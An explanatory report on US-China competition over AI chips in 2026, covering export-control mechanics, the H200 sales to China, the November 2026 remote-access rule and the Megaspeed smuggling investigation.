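# Geopolitical competition over AI in 2026: great-power rivalry, export controls and the prospects for cooperation

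## What the powers compete over, and how export controls work

States, above all the United States and China, are competing for the means of building and using advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including specialized chips, the models that run on them, and the machines and materials needed to make the chips. Governments want these for economic growth and military strength. The main American instrument is the export control, a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government license. China has responded with its own export controls on rare earths and other manufacturing inputs. Europe makes some of the machines that nobody else can make, but few of the leading models, and faces pressure from both sides. The competition intensified on several fronts in 2026, but the United States and China also agreed that year to hold a dialogue on AI and to set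 up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

### Compute and the chip supply chain

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. During training, chips process vast amounts of text and other data to adjust a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of internal numbers that determine its behavior. This can take more than 100 days for the largest models. Running a trained model to answer requests, with its parameters fixed, is called inference. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular service produces so many that inference also fills whole data centers. Training a large model requires many chips in constant, fast communication with one another, while inference depends more on memory and is easier to run on weaker or scattered chips.

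The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. This figure covers ownership rather than location and leaves out smuggled chips. That omission may be large, since Epoch AI's median guess is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute.

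American companies design most leading AI chips. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centers, supply much of the rest. American companies also make most of the software that engineers use to lay out chips.

The powers also compete over the machines that make chips from a design. The critical one is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and it also leads in the older kind, which uses deep ultraviolet light. American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron dominate the markets for most other chipmaking equipment.

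TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, though its plants in the United States began to contribute in 2025. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. South Korea leads in making this memory, through SK Hynix and Samsung. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks these three components (advanced logic, memory and packaging) because a shortage of any of them limits how many finished chips the industry can ship.

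The United States also leads at the last stage, data centers. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the country, more than ten times as many as in any other. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

The United States holds both ends of the supply chain and relies on allies and partners for the middle. It still takes the largest share of the value added in the wider semiconductor industry, 37% according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Devices Industry 2026*. China is strong in electronics assembly, several raw materials that chipmakers need, and older "mature" chips. It has about half of global capacity for mature chips, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Epoch AI estimates from its modeling that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed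 to a shock in chip supply as the American economy.

### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most export controls on chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code and a technical description; the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. It also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and other organizations that the government thinks act against American security or foreign policy. An exporter whose product or customer falls under these controls generally needs a license. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy help decide on applications, but BIS chairs the committee that settles disagreements.

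Much then depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a special reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they judge it against stated conditions, with no lean towards refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from the first policy to the second. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. However, BIS has at times granted licenses under a presumption of denial, and under case-by-case review it can still refuse an application that meets every condition.

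Because the chips are made in Taiwan, a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would catch very little. BIS therefore uses two rules to control foreign-made goods. Under the *de minimis* test, a foreign product falls under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 10% or 25%. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so this second rule can require a Taiwanese manufacturer to get US permission before it makes an advanced chip for a Chinese customer. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company on the Entity List, still got its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC by ordering through other design firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and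 China* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued most of its big chip controls as interim final rules, which take legal effect before the public comments on them. Ordinary US regulations start as proposals and become binding only after a comment period. BIS defended this practice in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. But companies have to obey rules that nobody outside government has had much chance to check. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 text. BIS disagreed but still simplified the chip calculation.

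That calculation produces a chip's *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of steps, in trillions per second, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Neural network computation consists mostly of these steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers therefore scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

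Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the most tightly controlled class. So does one with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. A second class covers somewhat weaker data-center chips, with a minimum TPP of 1,600 or 2,400 depending on their density.

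### From October 2022 to December 2025

Before 2022 the United States mostly targeted particular companies, Huawei above all. On October 7, 2022, it switched to restricting a whole country's access to a technology, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) limited sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and some of the machines for making them. Washington then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers. Unlike the United States, the Dutch and Japanese governments generally don't control what a buyer later re-exports, and they may license sales that BIS would refuse.

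The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. It applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips, so Nvidia cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained well-known models on H800s. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test and relying on TPP and performance density (National Law Review). It also required licenses for exports to many more countries, to make diversion harder, and for sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 suited to inference.

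In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted the parts and tools that China would need to make such chips at home. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment and restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China. A companion rule added 140 Chinese and China-linked organizations to the Entity List.

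The most ambitious rule came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, dated January 15, 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The United States and 18 close partners could trade the chips freely. Most other countries could buy them through approved data centers. These sales had a presumption of approval, but the rule capped the total computing power any company could place in any one country. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. BIS also controlled model weights (a model's trained parameters) for the first time. This control covered the most advanced closed models and exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download.

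This framework never operated. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying it burdened business and slowed innovation. Governments in the middle group had also resented being placed there. BIS did not formally remove the text until November 2026, and in the intervening eighteen months it neither enforced the framework nor replaced it.

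Policy on direct sales to China changed direction more than once in 2025. In April BIS required a license for Nvidia's H20 and refused to grant one. In the summer it licensed both the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators, meanwhile, raised security concerns about the H20. In September BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, but in November it suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce. BIS also reportedly turned down a license for the B30, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation designed for China.

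At the start of December 2025, the United States still applied a presumption of denial to license applications for selling the strongest chips to China. It had licensed some weakened chips and had no general rule on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more capable chip than the H20.

### Three declared strategies

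The United States published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with the aim of global dominance in AI. The plan calls for fewer regulations and more data centers and power plants so that American companies can build faster. It also proposes exporting the full AI stack (chips, models, software, applications and standards) "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Washington's declared policy is therefore to spread American technology widely among friendly countries while denying rivals the best of it, but the plan leaves considerable room for dispute over how this applies to China's civilian companies.

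China's declared aim is self-reliance. In 2014, eight years before the American controls of 2022, a national policy set the goal of reaching a world-leading position in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that the last two Five-Year Plans it examines, the 13th and 14th, name technological self-reliance as a national priority, and that official support for open-source software grew alongside it. The "AI Plus" policy of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem. The international half of the strategy is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Beijing released in July 2025, days after the American plan. It presents AI as something for countries to share through cross-border open-source collaboration, pooled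 resources and lower barriers to adoption.

The European Union combines regulation with public investment. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose and places separate obligations on the makers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 builds on InvestAI, a program meant to mobilize €200 billion, most of it private, which includes a €20 billion fund for very large data centers known as gigafactories. Europe is far behind in model development, with 2 notable models in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China.

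### The case for chip controls and the case against

Supporters of controls argue that compute limits what an AI developer can do, so a country with much less of it will train weaker models and serve fewer users. They add that a handful of companies in friendly countries control the supply-chain chokepoints, so China will need some years to replace what it loses; some experts expect the gap to last until at least 2030. They also point to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts commercial technology to military use and so makes a promise of purely civilian use hard to check. *Export Control Loopholes* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee by a former White House and State Department official who worked on these policies, ranks controls on chips and chipmaking equipment among Washington's strongest instruments in its technological rivalry with Beijing.

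Opponents doubt that the controls will deny China the technology for long. CSIS describes Chinese manufacturers turning to domestic chips partly as a hedge against the next round of allied controls, and every such order helps a Chinese supplier improve. Jin and colleagues argue that uncertain access to foreign chips makes models that anyone can download, adapt and run on modest hardware more attractive, and that a rival ecosystem grows up around them. They show that this shift coincided with the controls, but not that the controls caused it. China can also buy from other countries. Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025, while China's imports of such equipment from all countries rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025. The American figure leaves out what US firms sell through third countries, so it overstates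 their loss, but the total suggests that buyers found other routes for much of what they wanted.

Much of the opposition also rests on a commercial premise, that revenue from China pays for American research and that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software stay tied to them. The Trump administration has adopted a version of this view. When it announced the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that conditional sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

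Supporters and opponents of export controls agree that Beijing eventually wants to do without American chips, but they disagree about how much American policy changes the pace. If China would push its own chips just as hard without controls, then sales only fill a gap until Chinese factories catch up, when Beijing can stop buying. If Chinese firms would keep choosing Nvidia for as long as they were allowed to, then controls create the demand that Huawei and others need. The answer may well differ between chips and the machines that make them, and between a total ban and a ban on only the newest generation.

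## Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China in exchange for a fee to the US government. According to JD Supra, a site where law firms publish client briefings, the fee was 25%, and the arrangement also covered a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the decision into a rule on January 15, 2026, and it took effect the same day with no public comment period.

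### What the January 2026 rule allows

Under the rule, BIS reviews license applications case by case for chips that meet three conditions. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000, and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor exchanges data with its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The last condition stops Nvidia from designing a new chip just below these limits, as it did under earlier limits with the A800 and H800.

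The buyer must be in China or Macau and can't be a military or military-intelligence user, a weapons program, or an organization on the Entity List. The rule covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from a third country, for resale inside China, and for the foreign sites of companies headquartered in China. An H200 for an Alibaba data center in Hangzhou could therefore get case-by-case review, while the same chip for an Alibaba site in Malaysia would be refused by default.

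China may receive at most half as much of a given chip, measured in total TPP, as American customers have received since its launch. Further American deliveries therefore raise the Chinese allowance. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order, and that making the chips for China won't use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. The capacity promise is hard for outsiders to check, because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on closely related production processes.

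Before each shipment leaves, a laboratory with no stake in the deal must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there, but it may test a sample instead of every chip.

The customer checks also cover the buyer's own customers. A Chinese company that rents out computing power has to explain how it screens its clients, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and several other places. The buyer must keep military users from using the chips or any models trained on them. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" what exporters certify, but much of that information comes from the Chinese buyer.

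The government collects its 25% through an import tariff rather than through the rule, which contains no payment clause. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the rule covers only exports from the United States and requires testing there, so every chip has to enter the country and incur the tariff before it can go to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) credits the arrangement to Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The detour through the United States matters legally because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, still called the arrangement an unconstitutional export tax in a letter of November 12, according to the timeline in Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*.

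### How the H200 compares with the H20

Until this decision, the best Nvidia chip that Washington had recently licensed for China was the H20. TPP gives a simple comparison of the two. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H200, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. BIS doesn't count this shortcut, so the relevant figure is half as large, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by the bit length gives the TPP:

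H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H200 therefore has about 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20. The table uses the manufacturers' published specifications to compare the H20, the H200, the AMD chip named in the rule, and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 with the ceilings.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Share of the 21,000 ceiling | Memory bandwidth (GB/s; ceiling 6,500) |
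|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | just under 100% | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 |

BIS seems to have set the processing ceiling to fit AMD's chip, which leaves the H200 well below the ceiling and excludes Blackwell chips. The H20 is so weak because Nvidia designed it for an older limit. For a chip of its density, the 2023 controls begin at a TPP of 2,400.

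The H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast as the H20's (last column). Since inference depends heavily on memory and training on raw processing power, the H200 is a much bigger improvement over the H20 for companies that train models than for those that serve them.

### Licenses and deliveries

Almost no H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. In late February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

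By May Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, so American permission was not the obstacle. Reports of each company's allowance range from 75,000 to 100,000 chips. In November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish license information for Nvidia and AMD (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Reuters reported that the United States had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months (*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026).

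Beijing was the obstacle to H200 sales. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of the chips for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and they wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story that recounts these reports, attributes the limits to concern about dependence on American technology.

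ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy still had to stay outside the mainland. For many of the chips, that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

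Accounts of what happened in the autumn differ. On September 19 Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips, under a headline saying that none had shipped. But Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on October 25. The headline was too strong, because some chips had been delivered in August, but it was right about most of the orders. In early November people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Beijing still had not approved large imports. They said several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, small quantities had arrived through intermediaries, and about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong.

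The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of those chips, each would have cost $4,000. Reuters reported that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times the price a year earlier. Even the earlier price works out at roughly $38,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At $24,000 to $38,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 60,000 to 100,000 chips, which is much more consistent with several companies holding 10,000 each. Either the stockpile was far smaller than Reuters' sources believed, or Nvidia had not recorded most of it as sales to China.

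### What the chips would add to China's compute

Each H200 counts as one H100 equivalent because it has the same TPP as the H100; Nvidia mainly changed the memory. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that just over 5% of the total is Chinese-owned, which implies a Chinese stock of about 855,000. Including Epoch AI's guess about smuggled chips would raise that to nearly 1.3 million.

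| H200s | Where the number comes from | Addition to the recorded stock | Addition with smuggled chips in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000–100,000 | Rough estimate from Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales | 7–12% | 5–8% |
| 200,000 | Upper end of Beijing's reported approvals | 23% | 16% |
| 600,000 | Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 70% | 47% |
| 900,000 | US approvals in six months, treated as all H200s | 105% | 70% |

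These percentages are rough because the American approvals include AMD chips and the figure for China's stock of computing power relies on estimates from two different publications. But the range is wide enough to matter for the policy debate. The sales Washington approved could have roughly doubled the computing power Chinese companies were known to own, while the sales Nvidia appears to have made added perhaps a tenth.

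### The argument for selling

Huang has made the commercial case most persistently. The first principle in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for a Senate hearing on December 3, is that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. On this view, each sale in China ties developers to Nvidia's software and takes business from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Technopolis News reports that in April Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

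The case for selling H200s rests partly on Chinese demand, for which the evidence is strong. Demand from Chinese companies tripled the unofficial price of an H200 server in a year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. If these companies were free to choose, they would probably buy much more from Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers would lose business.

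But Beijing limits how Chinese companies can use the H200. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said before the January rule that China was rejecting the chip in favor of domestic ones, according to Particle News, which also relays a Bloomberg report that Beijing was weighing up to $70 billion in support for its chipmakers. The import limits introduced in 2026 let Chinese companies use the H200 for training, where domestic chips are furthest behind, and reserved inference for domestic suppliers. As long as Beijing can set that division, Chinese chipmakers can't lose their home market because of an American license.

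The claim about software is stronger. Developers who train on H200s keep using Nvidia's tools, which may make them somewhat more likely to buy Nvidia chips again. But how much this benefits the United States depends on how long Beijing allows the imports, and it could withdraw its approvals at any time.

### The argument against selling

Chris McGuire, the former official who testified in favor of chip controls in 2025, estimates that the H200 sales would advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January that the chips would "supercharge" China's military modernization. The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales in the administration's first public testimony on the new policy (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales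 to China*, 2026).

The length of the boost depends on the number of chips and on how fast China's compute would have grown without them. If China's stock would otherwise have grown as fast as the world's, about 3.3-fold a year, all 900,000 licensed chips would bring China forward by about seven months. For McGuire's estimate of two to three years to hold, the stock would have to grow by only 27% to 43% a year without them. The estimate is easier to defend if one counts only the chips that Chinese factories can make, because that base is smaller. On either measure, the estimate seems to require sales on the scale that Washington licensed, and deliveries through October were probably about a tenth of that.

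The military premise depends on whether the customer checks work, and the published licenses give some reason to doubt that they do. All four Chinese companies that Mast's committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to Reuters. Being on that list doesn't by itself rule out an export license, so the approvals may have followed the rule, but they fit poorly with its ban on military users. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, although its office was empty and it had ties to a blacklisted firm, Wise Road.

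Speed may have been part of the problem. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). All this suggests that BIS couldn't be confident of preventing the Chinese military from using licensed H200s, though it doesn't prove that the military has used one.

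Critics also argue that China will replace American chips whatever Washington sells, so sales help Chinese AI companies without slowing Chinese chipmakers. Beijing's behavior in 2026 fits this view, since it turned away chips that its own companies wanted. But American controls may have created the demand for Chinese chips. By 2026 Chinese officials had seen Washington ban chip sales, license them and ban them again, so they had good reason to doubt that sales would stay legal. Because the January rule loosened controls after three years of tightening, China's response to it could not show how China would have behaved if the United States had never imposed them.

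Opposition in Congress was broad from the start. Roll Call (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 on January 21 to advance Mast's bill, despite resistance inside the White House. The bill would require licenses to export certain chips.

### The position in December 2026

Nvidia stopped direct sales to China in November. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips there and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

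Several explanations are plausible. Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, so further shipments might only have added to the stock in Hong Kong. Nvidia was also in political trouble. Huang had resigned the week before over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The day before Kress spoke, the administration had tightened its rules on chips in other countries. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new board chair, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace".

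The board reinstated Huang on November 23, but H200 sales to China did not resume. In his statement to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang repeated the case for building on American technology and added that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. The statement did not mention resuming H200 sales. The committee's leaders were hostile. Tim Scott, its Republican chair, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him.

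In early December, the United States still had a policy of considering H200 sales to China, but Nvidia was selling none, and China had not agreed to large imports. The committee's next witness is Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issued the licenses. Lutnick agreed to testify in public on December 17 after Scott threatened a subpoena, and the committee has authorized one in case he fails to appear (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

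## The November 2026 rule on chips in overseas data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. It could send its data to a data center in Malaysia, for instance, use the chips there and download the results. No chips entered China, and BIS did not regard the service as an export. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that export controls did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By 2026 remote access had become a "path of least resistance" around the chip controls, in the words of the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

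Buying chips abroad was already harder than renting them, because the 2023 controls applied to Chinese companies wherever they operated. BIS restated this in May 2026 guidance, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarizes. Alibaba therefore needed a license to put Nvidia chips in its own Malaysian data center, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

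Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a post on a data-center contractor's blog, describes two such deals. In one, the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In the other, Tencent signed $1.2 billion in contracts for 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider. The blog is weak evidence for the details, but if the numbers are even roughly right, Chinese companies were renting chips that the US government would not let them buy.

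### One purchase before and after the rule

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, installs them in a data center in Johor, and rents half of them to an AI developer in Shanghai.

Before the rule, the sale needed no license in practice, because the buyer was not Chinese and BIS was not enforcing the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system. The chips went from Taiwan to Johor, and BIS had no authority over their rental to the developer. The developer's engineers logged in from Shanghai, trained a model and copied its parameters back to China.

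Under the new rule, the seller needs a license simply because the chips are going to a Malaysian company in Malaysia. If the seller knows about the Shanghai customer, it needs a license for a second reason: 1,000 B200s have more computing power than the rule lets a data center provide to Chinese companies without permission. If the Malaysian company finds that customer a year after delivery, it must get a license itself before it starts the service. Both companies must also investigate who their customers are and who owns them.

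The second license depends on what the seller knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking.

### What the rule requires

The main control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to data centers outside the United States that provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. The rule calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) throughout, as a recent executive order requires.

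"Significant" means a TPP above 12,000,000, added up over all the chips involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Using the TPP figures for individual chips, that works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 B200s

The Shanghai customer's 1,000 B200s come to three times the limit. If the Blackwell chips in the reported Indonesian and Japanese deals perform like B200s, the Indonesian deal was about 7 times the limit and the Japanese deal about 45 times. The limit is low by industry standards. It equals 758 H200s, which is less than a thousandth of the computing power that Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025.

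A customer might try to stay below the limit by renting from several sites, so the rule counts "linked" data centers together. These are sites that share resources and balance work over a network as though they were one. The rule might not cover a company that rented 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators. That arrangement would suit inference but not the training of a large model, the use that worries BIS most.

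The control also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. But a chip that runs a recommender system can later be used to train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is using the chip for.

BIS will review license applications for these data centers case by case, but the January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for chips going to the foreign sites of Chinese companies. Under the rules, a Chinese company therefore now has a better chance of renting chips in Johor than of installing its own there. This is probably because a third party still controls rented chips and can cut the customer off, though BIS could have applied the same presumption of denial to rentals.

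Exporters now need a separate, country-specific license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without this license, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the export control system.

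A third part of the rule concerns chip factories. A factory such as TSMC's must presume that any advanced processor it is asked to make is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise. The new rule gives designers in countries subject to the chip licenses fewer ways to rebut that presumption, which makes it harder for a company to order chips from TSMC indirectly, as Huawei did.

The rule took effect on November 19, when the government published it in the *Federal Register*, three days after BIS released the text. News reports gave different starting dates, and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that it would take effect in 90 days. The 90 days apply only to data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. They must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or they "face future export restrictions".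 Applying by then is not enough, so some of them depend on how quickly BIS processes applications. The public can comment until January 19, two months after the rule took effect.

### Megaspeed

The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of the cloud company Megaspeed. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), described the rule as following the scrutiny brought by the scandal. The scandal may have determined when the rule came out, but it probably did not cause it, since Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" and companies had expected parts of it.

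According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and became an Nvidia customer. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the American government's chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs that chips were being diverted. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents also inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation.

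Megaspeed is accused of helping to send servers to China, which US law already prohibited, and related companies are accused of selling computing power to Chinese customers. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarized in ReporterWorld's *Nvidia chip network* (2026), connects a network of such companies to a Chinese national facing fraud charges in Singapore. Renting out chips in this way was generally lawful before November 19, so it would not by itself show that anyone had broken export rules. The new remote-access control addresses these rentals, while the country licenses and the duty to investigate customers are more relevant to the alleged server shipments.

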